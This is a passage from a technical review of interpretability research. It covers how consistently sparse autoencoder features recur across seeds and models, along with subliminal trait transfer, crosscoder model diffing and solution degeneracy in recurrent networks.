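Several differences in design probably contribute to the gap. The best TopK dictionary on Pythia-160M had half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose's and used k = 20, the lowest value that Song and colleagues tried. Paulo and Belrose's findings suggest that both choices should raise agreement. The two studies also used activity from different parts of the model.

Paulo and Belrose found ReLU dictionaries more consistent than TopK ones, while Song and colleagues found them the least consistent of all. This reversal is harder to explain, but part of the reason may be that many latents in the second study's ReLU dictionaries were rarely or never active. Such latents are unlikely to have close matches in another dictionary, so they lower the average over the whole dictionary. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), which tracks how often features reappear across many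 dictionaries, finds JumpReLU more stable than TopK. No activation rule is clearly the most consistent in every setting.

Song and colleagues also found that common features recur more reliably than rare ones. The average similarity was 0.51 for the rarest group of features and 0.96 for the most frequent. A high overall score can therefore hide poor agreement on rare features. They warn that emphasizing consistency could lead people to overlook rare but important features, such as those for languages with little training text.

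### When a dictionary is unique in theory

Song and colleagues support their position with a theorem from earlier work on sparse coding. It shows that two dictionaries of the same size must be identical, apart from the order and scale of their latents, if both reconstruct the data perfectly with at most k active latents per input, the data contain enough different combinations of latents, and both dictionaries meet the spark condition. A dictionary meets this condition when no two different combinations of at most k of its latents produce the same activity.

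The boat example meets the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because (3, 4) could then be either a boat or a mixture of fur and stripes. In general, the condition requires any 2k directions to be linearly independent, so k can be at most half the number of dimensions in the layer. Lim and colleagues used a layer with 512 dimensions, so their dictionaries at k = 256 were exactly at this limit, which may be one reason the agreement between those dictionaries collapsed.

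The theorem's requirement on the data is far out of reach for real dictionaries. The number of combinations that it uses is

k × (number of ways to choose k latents from the dictionary)²

For 16,384 latents and k = 20, the formula gives more than 10¹³⁰ combinations. That many are sufficient for the proof but may not be necessary in practice. In a small artificial test with 16 features and k = 3, the formula gives 940,800, but TopK SAEs recovered the true features with an average similarity of 0.97 from 50,000 examples, while ReLU SAEs reached 0.63.

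The test was favourable to TopK because the researchers gave it the correct number of latents and the correct k. Nobody knows either number for a language model. Song and colleagues therefore treat their scores on real models as evidence of approximate consistency and don't claim that the theorem guarantees it.

### Methods that make dictionaries more consistent

The simplest methods follow from the comparisons above and include smaller dictionaries, fewer active latents and longer training. Other methods change how the SAE learns.

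Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a small weight-decay penalty to TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of active latents that met Paulo and Belrose's strict rule across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But the penalty also left about 90% of the latents inactive. At k = 40, 1,699 of 16,384 remained active, and 35% of those is about 600 features. Without the penalty, 2% of 16,384 would be about 330. The number of shared features therefore grew much less than the percentage did. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would learn largely the same features, but they didn't test this.

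Without the penalty, fewer than 10% of their latents had a decoder match above 0.7, compared with 64% in Lim and colleagues' later study at k = 64, although both used TopK SAEs on the third layer of the same model. The later study used half as many latents, and its results also depended strongly on the length of training. The training recipe can therefore change the share of matched latents by more than 50 percentage points even when the model is the same.

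A second method, from *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026), fixes the dot product of each latent's encoder and decoder weights at 1. In ordinary SAEs, this dot product is close to 1 for many latents and close to 0 for a substantial group of others, and latents with a higher value are more likely to recur in another dictionary. Fixing the value removes some of the freedom that could let different seeds produce different dictionaries.

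On Gemma 2 2B, the method made dictionaries of about 65,000 latents more similar across seeds, and the improvement appeared early in training. It left almost no latents inactive, so it doesn't raise agreement by using fewer latents. Some of the gain could come from activating latents that would otherwise have stayed inactive and unmatched.

Researchers can also train dictionaries to agree. Mutual Feature Regularization trains two SAEs together and penalises differences between them. This may produce better features, but the agreement is not independent evidence that those features belong to the model.

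A shared starting point can have the same effect unintentionally. Brzozowski and Chung report that Archetypal SAEs, another design intended to be stable, appear stable because every run starts from the same clusters of data points. Paulo and Belrose learned that Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, used the same seed for every dictionary. They suspect this helped another team match features between neighbouring layers. A comparison between models would need dictionaries with independent seeds, and a second dictionary for each model to show how much disagreement comes from the method alone.

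## Tests of whether the features that do not recur matter

Many features that appear in only one dictionary have a clear meaning, but that doesn't show whether the model's predictions depend on them. One test is to remove these features and measure how much worse the predictions get. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*.

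The researchers trained 96 TopK dictionaries on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. All used the same billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The researchers took one dictionary as a reference and, for each of its features, counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature. A feature with a match in 76 of the 95 has an estimated reappearance probability of 0.8.

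On average, a feature had a probability of about 0.75 of returning in another dictionary. The researchers call a feature stable if it returned in at least 95% of the other dictionaries and unstable if it returned in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and another 10% were unstable. The remaining 38% must average about 0.6 for the overall average to be 0.75.

Training the dictionaries for longer doesn't eliminate the unstable group. Its share fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens. But the stable share collapsed when the researchers fitted dictionaries to a GPT-2 with random weights instead of a trained one.

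### Why more features recurred than in earlier counts

The average reappearance probability is also the expected share of features that appear in a single other dictionary, so the 75% can be compared with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found for Pythia-160M and the 30% they found for Llama 3 8B. The studies differ in several ways that could explain the gap.

One difference between the two studies is the matching rule. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions and let several features share a partner, though one-to-one matching gave nearly the same set of matches. Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to agree, which may have made a larger difference by lowering their figures.

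Paulo and Belrose also studied a different part of the model, the output of an MLP instead of the residual stream. In their tests on GPT-2, however, dictionaries for the residual stream agreed less than dictionaries for the MLPs, so this difference should have lowered the 75%. They didn't find the same pattern in Pythia.

Dictionary size and the choice of model can't explain the 42%. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries of 32,768 features, the same size as those that gave the 42%, on a version of Pythia-160M. At layers 4 and 7, about 56% of the features were stable, so the stable features alone exceeded 42%. The encoder requirement, the part of the model or the training recipe could still explain the lower figure.

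Dictionary size may matter more for the 30% figure, which came from dictionaries eight times as large as those for GPT-2. At layer 7 of Pythia, doubling the dictionary to 65,536 features raised the unstable share from 10% to 47%. No other layer or model in the study showed such a jump.

### The effect of removing unstable features

The researchers masked a feature by setting its value to zero and leaving the rest of the dictionary's sum unchanged. Masking a rarely active feature changes few tokens, and unstable features were active on only 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. To allow for this difference, the researchers masked four unstable features for every stable one. The unstable set therefore accounted for about 1.6 times as many activations, so the comparison should, if anything, exaggerate the importance of unstable features.

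They measured the effect on reconstruction, where the full dictionary explained 89% of the variance in the layer's activity. They also replaced the layer's activity with the masked reconstruction, ran the rest of GPT-2, and measured its error in predicting the next token.

Masking unstable features barely changed the reconstruction and raised the prediction error only modestly. Masking far fewer stable features did much more damage to both. The researchers plot these effects as curves without giving numerical values. The dictionary had about 1,600 unstable features, so the largest possible comparison is between masking all of them and masking about 400 stable ones, or 5% of the stable group.

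Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from features pooled across runs. After brief tuning, a dictionary that started from the features most likely to recur reconstructed the activity about as well as an ordinary one. A dictionary that started from the features least likely to recur did worse than one that started from random weights with the same amount of training. This suggests that a good dictionary doesn't have to start with unstable features. However, tuning made some features in the first dictionary less likely to recur, which the researchers take as a sign that less stable directions can help with reconstruction.

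### What unstable features respond to

Unstable features mostly respond to the surface form of text. The researchers had a language model describe each feature from examples. Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of descriptions for unstable features and 11% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. One unstable feature responded to words that start with "Tor", and another to words that contain "div". One stable feature responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, and another to reflexive pronouns.

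GPT-5 sorted 100 features into stable and unstable groups with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone. But unstable features could still be meaningful, since at least 1,020 of them had descriptions that predicted their activity with more than 70% accuracy.

A good description is weak evidence that a feature belongs to the model, because dictionaries for the random GPT-2 also produced features with high description scores. A summary of the study therefore recommends stability across seeds as a "practical faithfulness filter and null check".

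### A missing feature or a plane divided differently

A feature without a match may be missing from the other dictionary, or the other dictionary may divide the same region along different axes, as with the units in the rotated tiger layer. For example, two dictionaries could each use three latents to describe activity that varies within a plane, but choose different directions for them.

| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
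|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary A | (1, 0) | (−0.5, 0.87) | (−0.5, −0.87) |
| Dictionary B | (0.5, 0.87) | (−1, 0) | (0.5, −0.87) |

Each latent in A is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in B, a similarity of 0.5, so no latent has a match. Yet both dictionaries can represent every point in the plane using positive amounts of at most two latents. For example, A's latent 1 is the sum of B's latents 1 and 3. The number of matched features would be zero, just as it would if B had no latents in the plane.

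Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence that real dictionaries often differ in this way. They first measured the effective rank of each group of features, which is roughly the number of dimensions over which its directions spread. Using equal numbers of features from each group, they got about 450 to 500 of the layer's 768 dimensions (0.59 to 0.65) for unstable features and about 620 (0.80 to 0.81) for stable ones. The unstable features therefore spread over fewer dimensions than the stable ones, but still over more than half of the layer's total.

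They then tested whether the region recurs. They found the main directions spanned by one dictionary's unstable features and measured how much these directions captured of the variance among another dictionary's unstable features. The directions captured nearly as much variance there as in the original dictionary. This comparison matters because 500 of 768 dimensions would capture about 65% of the variance of random directions by chance.

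The researchers trained a simple classifier on one dictionary to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions. It worked almost as well on another dictionary, which supported the result.

One test of whether a shared subspace could produce unstable features used artificial data with 32 dimensions and 100 known features. Eighty pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Dictionaries trained from different seeds almost always recovered the 80, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. The part of the dictionary that described the plane was still more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

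Rotation within the plane probably doesn't fully explain the 25%. At a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, a latent matches any direction within about 46 degrees, so 20 latents spread around a plane would match almost everything in it. Other causes may be that many of the learned latents mixed the plane with other directions, or that the dictionaries had only a few latents for it. But in a region of 450 dimensions, two random directions almost never have a similarity of 0.7, so a different choice of axes could easily remove most matches.

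The artificial data also had a correct set of 20 features, which the researchers partly recovered by clustering what the dictionary had failed to explain. Finding the right subspace therefore doesn't guarantee finding the features in it. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this mechanism explains every unstable feature in a real model.

### What the masking test leaves open

A small average effect doesn't rule out a large effect on rare inputs. If a feature is active on one token in a million, and removing it adds 5 to the prediction error on that token, the average error rises by only 0.000005. Matching the groups by frequency shows that a typical activation of an unstable feature matters less than one of a stable feature, but the unstable group could still contain a few vital features. To find them, researchers would have to remove features one at a time and measure the error only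 on the tokens where each is active.

Masking also tests only the features in the dictionary. The dictionary's reconstruction missed about 11% of the variance in the layer's activity, and the test can't show whether the model needs that part.

A more basic limit is that all 96 dictionaries describe the same trained GPT-2. A feature that only this training run learned could still appear in every dictionary and count as stable. The masking test therefore provides much evidence about which dictionary features to trust, but little about whether a model's idiosyncratic features matter. Nandan and colleagues did compare models with different seeds when they ablated GPT-2 neurons, but they did not use matched controls.

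### Whether matching features have the same effect

Features with closely matching directions may still do different things. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that longer training makes decoder directions agree across seeds, but that there is less agreement in when the features are active and what they do.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested the effects of removing matched features in DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks that turn images into vectors. In each of three settings, Li trained five dictionaries with different seeds and paired sampled features with their best one-to-one matches in the other dictionaries, giving 2,560 pairs per setting. Li removed one feature of each pair, separately removed the other, and compared the resulting changes in the network's output. A pair passed if the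 squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change.

| Setting | Pairs with close directions | Pairs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 20% | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 52% | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11, half-size dictionary | 79% | 70% |

Pairs counted as close if their encoder and decoder similarities both exceeded 0.7, a rule much like Paulo and Belrose's. No other pairs passed, and neither did any pairs that Li matched at random. But at layer 6 of DINOv2, 41% of the close pairs failed, so counting shared features by how similar their directions are can substantially overstate how many have the same effect.

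Li also tested whether a mixture of features from the other dictionary could reproduce a feature's effect, as it might if the two dictionaries divided the same subspace differently. For features without a close match, it almost never could. Each setting had between 544 and 2,048 such features, and even a weighted mixture of all the other dictionary's features passed the test for at most 11 of them.

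This limits the shared-subspace explanation but doesn't refute it, because two dictionaries can contain the same information without allowing the same edits. In the plane above, the activity (0.5, 0.87) is the sum of latents 1 and 2 in dictionary A, but latent 1 alone in dictionary B. Removing A's latent 1 subtracts (1, 0). No multiple of B's only active latent equals (1, 0), so B can't reproduce the change, even though it spans the same plane.

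### Traits that pass mainly between copies of one model

Subliminal learning provides evidence about the seed of the model itself. In a typical experiment, researchers give a teacher model a preference for owls and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They then train a student model on the numbers, which contain no reference to owls, and the student also comes to prefer owls. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, found no transfer between models that started from different weights. If so, the numbers must depend on structure specific to one training run.

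*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains how this could work in a small image classifier. The network has ten outputs for digits and some extra outputs with no task, all fed by the same layers. The teacher trains only on digits, but this changes the shared layers and therefore the extra outputs. A student with the same starting weights then trains only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. It still learns to recognise digits with accuracy well above chance.

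For a single training step, the change in the student's digit scores is proportional to

M Mᵀ g

Here g is the change that would most improve the teacher's score on an example, and M describes how training on the extra outputs affects the digit scores through the shared layers. Like the square of a number, M Mᵀ can't be negative, so the student's scores can't move against g. If the two networks start from different weights, the two factors differ and this is no longer guaranteed. In these experiments, the student learned only if it started from the same weights as the teacher.

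Several studies of language models also found that transfer depends on the model:

- In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model trained on numbers from a cat-loving Qwen teacher named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers. A Llama model trained on the same numbers did so in a few percent.
- In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen teacher's skill at counting letters passed to a student from the same base model but not to a Nemotron model, although Nemotron could learn the skill directly.
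- Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, which suggests that meaningless quirks of the weights can carry the signal.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They find that a teacher's preference acts much like a fixed vector added to its activity. A vector for liking cats, for example, makes any model talk more about cats, but its side effects on unrelated outputs such as numbers differ between models. A student with the same internal structure as the teacher can reproduce the teacher's side effects by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference.

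But models from different families differ in much more than their seed. Tang and colleagues separated the possible causes by using versions of Pythia-160M and OLMo-1B that shared only some parts of their training. They counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured by how much each of these students' preference exceeded that of its own control.

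| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: starting weights, not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: starting weights, not training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo: training text, not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 |
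| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary for transfer in language models, contrary to what Hadley and Gultepe conclude. They help considerably in Pythia but not in OLMo. In both families, transfer is strongest by far between copies of the same finished model, so the structure that transfer needs depends on the whole training run, not just on the starting weights.

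This run-specific structure affects the model's outputs, so it can't consist only of features that later layers don't use, like the grass unit in the tiger network. But the outputs it affects are ones that the training task constrains only loosely. Ordinary text does little to determine which numbers a model should choose when asked for a random list, so two runs can differ there with almost no effect on training loss.

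Some of the signal is simply how often the teacher begins a list with each number. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random at those frequencies. The random lists preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer between copies of the same model in Pythia and 5 to 36% in OLMo.

The strength of the effect also depends on how the student learns. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that the effect disappears when researchers train all the student's weights instead of a small set of added ones, but Tang and colleagues still found it in Pythia-160M when they trained all the weights. When their students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, preferences also passed between different models, and copies of the same model had no consistent advantage.

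## Dictionary features compared between separately trained models

Researchers have to compare dictionaries for different models to learn how much two training runs share. This is harder than comparing two dictionaries for one model, because the models have different coordinates. The residual stream has no preferred basis, so one run can represent fur along the direction (1, 0) and another along (0, 1) without computing anything different. The cosine similarity between those directions is 0, even though both represent fur.

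To compare features between models, researchers either match features that are active on the same inputs or train one dictionary on several models at once. With either method, some of the disagreement comes from the dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose found a mismatch even between dictionaries for a single model, and that mismatch is the baseline for any comparison between models.

### A report of random rotations between seeds

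To measure how far the coordinates differ, McCann (2026), in *Features of SAEs are universal*, applied the SAE from one of nine Pythia-70M models, each trained with a different seed, to the activity of the others. From the second block onward, the explained variance was negative, so the SAE did worse than predicting the average activity for every token.

McCann then found the rotation that brought each model's activity closest to the first model's. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85 to 99% of the variance. The rotations looked random. Their distances from the identity matrix averaged 31.99, and the expected distance for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is √(2 × 512) = 32.

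This agrees with the theory that the residual stream can rotate freely, but it is weaker evidence about features than the post's title suggests. In McCann's baseline, the SAE also explained 94 to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activity. A high score after rotation may therefore show only that the two models spread their activity over directions in similar proportions. McCann also appears to have fitted and tested each rotation on the same batch of text, and a rotation in 512 dimensions has about 131,000 free angles to fit.

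McCann reports that about 98% of decoder directions had a match above 0.5 in another seed's dictionary before any rotation, which is hard to reconcile with the other findings. If the coordinates differed by a random rotation, the best match among many thousands of directions would typically be about 0.2. The dictionaries might have started from the same weights and moved little during training, but McCann doesn't explain the discrepancy. Until someone else repeats the experiment, this remains one researcher's result on one small language model and a toy network.

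### Matching features by what activates them

An early comparison used two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The median feature in one model's dictionary had a correlation of 0.72 with its best match in the other, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons. Dictionaries can therefore reveal similarities between models that are harder to see in individual neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues later hoped. A poor match is harder to interpret, because the two models may have learned different things or the two dictionaries may have split the same concept differently.

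Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same pairing method to larger models. They worked in four steps:

1. They ran the same text through both models and paired each feature in one dictionary with the most correlated feature in the other.
2. They discarded features that respond mainly to punctuation, blank space or padding, and pairs that had no word in common among their five strongest activations.
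3. They discarded pairs with a correlation below 0.1 and cases in which several features had the same partner.
4. They compared the geometry of the features that remained.

The last step used two measures. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) takes the main directions in each set of features and measures how well linear maps can align them. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether features close together in one model have partners that are close together in the other.

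For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. RSA gave only 0.195, though random pairs scored almost zero. The retained features therefore matched much more closely after a linear map than in their distances from one another within each model.

These scores cover only a small share of the features. For layer 3 of Pythia-70M and layer 5 of Pythia-160M, each dictionary had 32,768 features. About 8,200 passed the token-based filters, and 4,796 (15%) remained after the matching was made one-to-one. Across the layers of these two models, between 1,880 and 7,553 features remained, or 6 to 23%. For Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, the share ranged from 8 to 28%.

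Neither the similarity score nor the percentage retained measures the fraction of features that the models share. The similarity score is high partly because the filters removed poor matches. The percentage retained is probably too low in some respects, because the filters would discard a feature for commas even if both models had it. The Pythia comparison also used only 30,000 tokens, so a feature active on one token in 10,000 would appear about three times, too few for a reliable correlation.

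Lan and colleagues claim only that parts of the feature spaces are alike. They acknowledge that the mismatches may come from the SAEs.

### When the dictionary matters more than the model

The share of features that Lan and colleagues retained in their comparisons depended heavily on the dictionaries. They typically retained about 20% with public dictionaries, some of which had been trained on 8 billion tokens, but only 2 to 4% with dictionaries they trained themselves on 100 million tokens. Even when they compared two dictionaries of different sizes for the same Pythia-70M, they retained fewer than 4%. A model compared with itself can therefore appear to share less than two different models do, if its dictionaries are worse.

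*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares language models before and after pruning, which removes some of their weights. After light pruning, 50 to 80% of features still had a match, but two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds matched on only 1.1 to 3.9% of features.

Dictionaries trained on a model and its pruned copy match far more often than two dictionaries trained on the same model, probably because the comparisons with pruned models all used the same dictionary seed, so the dictionaries started from the same weights. The paper presents its match rates as 18 to 29 times the noise floor, but that floor comes from dictionaries with different seeds.

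### One dictionary for three vision models

Training a single dictionary on several models avoids the need to match features between separate dictionaries. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one with 6,144 entries on the final layers of three image networks. ViT had been trained to classify labelled images, SigLIP to pair images with captions, and DINOv2 on images alone.

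Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three use the same list of entries. At each training step, one randomly chosen encoder encodes its model's activity, and each decoder is trained to reconstruct its own model's activity from that code. If entry 50 is active, the ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2 decoders each add a different direction to their reconstructions.

More than 1,000 dictionary entries were active about equally often in all three models (DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP). Another large group was active mainly in two of the three, and few entries were specific to one. But an entry can be active equally often in all three models without being active on the same images. On average, only 27% of an entry's activations in DINOv2 coincided with activations in both other models, compared with 33% for ViT and 34% for SigLIP.

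Thasarathan and colleagues also report that widely shared entries are more important. The number of image patches on which all three models activated an entry had a correlation of 0.63 with its importance, and 0.89 among entries with at least 1,000 such patches.

Part of this probably comes from how both quantities are measured. Importance is the squared length of an entry's average contribution to the reconstruction, so it rises with how often the entry is active. Suppose one entry is active on 1,000 patches and another on 10,000, at the same strength, and in each case all three models activate the entry on half of those patches. The more common entry has ten times as many joint activations and a hundred times the importance, although both are shared to the same degree. Importance also doesn't measure how much the models' outputs depend on an entry, because it is calculated from the reconstruction.

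The entries specific to DINOv2 are easier to interpret. They respond to lines that converge towards a vanishing point, to tilted views, and to the corners of box-shaped objects. DINOv2 learns partly by matching different crops and views of the same image, which could explain why it represents geometry that the others don't. SigLIP has entries that respond both to an object and to its written name, such as a star shape and the word "star". These differences come from different training objectives, so we can't use them to work out what changes when only the seed differs.

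### How joint training can create agreement

A joint dictionary can also merge different features into one entry. Suppose one network recognises tigers by their orange colouring and another by their round ears. Photographs of tigers activate both features, so the dictionary can use a single entry that represents orange in one network and ears in the other. That entry helps to reconstruct both networks' activity and would count as shared.

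At a similarity above 0.5, only 23% of the entries in Thasarathan and colleagues' joint dictionary also appeared in a dictionary trained on SigLIP alone, compared with 26% for DINOv2 and 38% for ViT. They conclude that joint training finds concepts that separate training may miss. Joint training might also produce spurious ones, and some of the mismatch presumably comes from ordinary variation between dictionaries.

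The risk is greater when the dictionary receives all the models' activity at once. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, examined crosscoders, which add the outputs of the models' encoders to make one code. The code therefore contains information about every model, whichever one it is supposed to describe. One model's encoder, used alone, generally couldn't reconstruct the other model's activity. But merging isn't inevitable. In artificial data with known shared and private factors, dictionaries trained with a term that rewards translation between models recovered the shared factors without erasing the private ones.

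In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) tested joint dictionaries on four language models of about a billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They selected each dictionary's active entries first using all four models together, then using each model alone. With an earlier method called SPARC, the dictionary explained 63% of the variance in Gemma's activity when the entries were selected jointly, but 25% when they were selected using Gemma alone.

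In half of the training steps, their own method uses one randomly picked model to select the entries for all four. The resulting dictionary explained 80% of the variance on average when entries were selected separately for each model, compared with 83% for separate dictionaries. An entry's activity was also 1.8 times as strongly correlated between models as the activity of features matched between separate dictionaries.

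The most informative result is that a code from one model explained about 75% of the variance in another model's activity on held-out text, close to the 80% it explained in its own model's activity. Much of the variation in one model's activity can therefore be predicted from another's, even across model families. The 75% figure is somewhat inflated because all four models, including the target, helped determine which dictionary entries were active. It also doesn't measure the share of features that the models have in common, since a few strong features can account for most of the variance. Ognev and colleagues conclude only that a shared dictionary can be learned for these four models.

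### Sorting features into shared and exclusive

Researchers also use crosscoders to find what is different about a model. Each entry has a direction in model A and another in model B, and the lengths of the two directions indicate how much each model uses it:

Δ = ½ × (1 + (length in B − length in A) / the larger of the two)

An entry with equal lengths in A and B has Δ = 0.5 and counts as shared, while an entry with zero length in A has Δ = 1 and counts as exclusive to B.

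Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, used a crosscoder to compare two small language models trained separately on the same data. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They classed 18,940 dictionary entries (82%) as shared, 3,226 as exclusive to the ordinary transformer and 910 as exclusive to the mixture of experts. The cut-off was lenient, since each entry has one direction per model and counted as shared if the shorter direction was at least 60% as long as the longer. The researchers had also reserved some entries as shared in advance, which raises the percentage.

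Chaudhari and colleagues also doubted sharing because many of the supposedly shared entries in an ordinary crosscoder had nearly perpendicular directions in the two models. This is weak evidence against sharing, since separately trained models have different coordinates anyway. Their remedy of forcing the reserved entries to have the same direction in both models is strange for the same reason.

The sorting also has biases that work in opposite directions. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) explains that an ordinary crosscoder favours shared entries because an entry that serves both models reduces two reconstruction errors, whereas an exclusive entry reduces only one. When the paper compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, even the 500 entries most biased towards Llama had directions in Qwen that were typically about an eighth as long as their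 directions in Llama. In tests on artificial data, crosscoders also learned exclusive features later than shared ones.

The researchers reserved 5% of the dictionary entries for each model alone. This uncovered features with clear effects, such as one in Qwen that controls agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Reserving entries also produced more false positives on the artificial data, and most of the exclusive features in real models didn't correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Because the researchers chose the 5% figure, it doesn't measure how much the models differ. They add that the other model may still represent the concept behind an exclusive feature, but without a matching direction for it.

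Crosscoders with an L1 penalty can produce the opposite error, in which a shared feature looks exclusive to one model. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version and found two ways this can happen.

In complete shrinkage, a feature is present in both models but weaker in one. The penalty can then push the feature's direction in that model to zero, because keeping it would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error.

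In latent decoupling, the crosscoder uses separate entries for the same feature in the two models. The penalty on an entry is its activity multiplied by the sum of its lengths in the two models. One entry with an activity of 5 and a length of 1 in each model has a penalty of 5 × (1 + 1) = 10. Two entries with the same activity, each with a length of 1 in only one model, have a total penalty of 5 + 5 = 10, so sharing an entry doesn't lower the penalty.

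Most entries that the L1 crosscoder classed as exclusive to the chat model had at least one of these problems. BatchTopK largely avoided them because it limits the number of active entries, and two entries use up more of that limit than one. But Minder and colleagues studied two versions of one model, so their result doesn't show that BatchTopK sorts features correctly when models are trained separately.

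### Dictionaries for untrained networks

Two models can also appear to share features because they are given the same text. A language model converts the word "tiger" to the same input vector each time, so even an untrained network can yield a dictionary feature that is active on that word. A second untrained network can yield one too, and the two features would match almost perfectly.

According to Lan and colleagues, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) found that dictionaries for transformers with random weights were about as interpretable as those for trained ones. The features from the random transformers tended to respond to single tokens rather than abstract concepts. Finding features that are interpretable, or that match between models, therefore does not prove that training produced them.

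Lan and colleagues ran a control of this kind by comparing Pythia-70M with a copy whose weights were random except for its trained token vectors. The similarity scores were very low, which suggests that training accounts for most of the geometric agreement they found elsewhere. They retained about 1% of features in this control, compared with 2 to 4% for trained models with similar dictionaries. Their usual 20% is not a fair comparison because it came from dictionaries with far more training.

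This control compares a trained network with an untrained one, but the text alone would produce the most agreement between two untrained networks. A better test would match features between two untrained networks with different random weights and subtract that result from the match between two trained ones. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports a sharp drop in stable features for an untrained GPT-2, but this doesn't provide that test because those dictionaries all described one network.

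### Whether these designs support a fraction

None of these studies gives a usable percentage for the features that two training runs share. Most compare models that differ in size, design or training objective. Only the one-layer comparison and McCann's experiment use models that differ only in seed, and neither separates differences between models from differences between dictionaries.

A better design would use several models that differ only in seed, with several dictionaries trained on each. Researchers could then divide the match rate between models by the match rate between dictionaries trained on the same model. If those rates were 30% and 40%, for example, the estimated shared fraction would be 75%.

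Even this estimate would probably be too high. Suppose half of a model's features occur in every training run, and every dictionary finds them. The other half are specific to the run, and a second dictionary for the same model finds only a fifth of them again. Two dictionaries for one model would then match on 60% of features, and dictionaries for two models on 50%, which gives a ratio of 83% although the true shared fraction is 50%. Researchers would therefore have to estimate the ratio separately for features that dictionaries recover reliably and for those they often miss.

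## Whether broader or harder tasks leave less free

How much of their representations networks share also depends on what they learned to do. The contravariance principle implies that networks trained on harder tasks should have more in common, because harder tasks have fewer solutions. Researchers can test this by changing the task while keeping the network's design fixed. The largest such test used recurrent networks, which process their input one step at a time. At each step, the units combine the new input with their activity from the previous step, so the network can retain information about earlier inputs.

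### Four tasks at several levels of difficulty

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks from neuroscience:

- Flip-flop memory: remember the last signal, +1 or −1, on each of several channels.
- Delayed discrimination: report which of two pulses was larger, after a delay between them.
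- Sine wave generation: produce a wave at the frequency that the input specifies.
- Path integration: keep track of a position from a series of directions and speeds.

They trained 50 networks of 128 units at each level of difficulty, each from different random starting weights. They usually made a task harder by adding channels, so that the network had to solve several copies of the task at once. For delayed discrimination, they also tried lengthening the delay and requiring the network to report the size of the difference as well as its sign. They stopped training soon after the error reached a fixed threshold, so the networks they compared performed about equally well.

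The researchers then compared the networks' dynamics, or how activity at one step leads to activity at the next. For each network they fitted a matrix that predicts the next pattern of activity from recent ones, and measured how far apart two matrices were after the rotation that best aligned them. They also compared the recurrent weights directly, after reordering the units to get the closest match.

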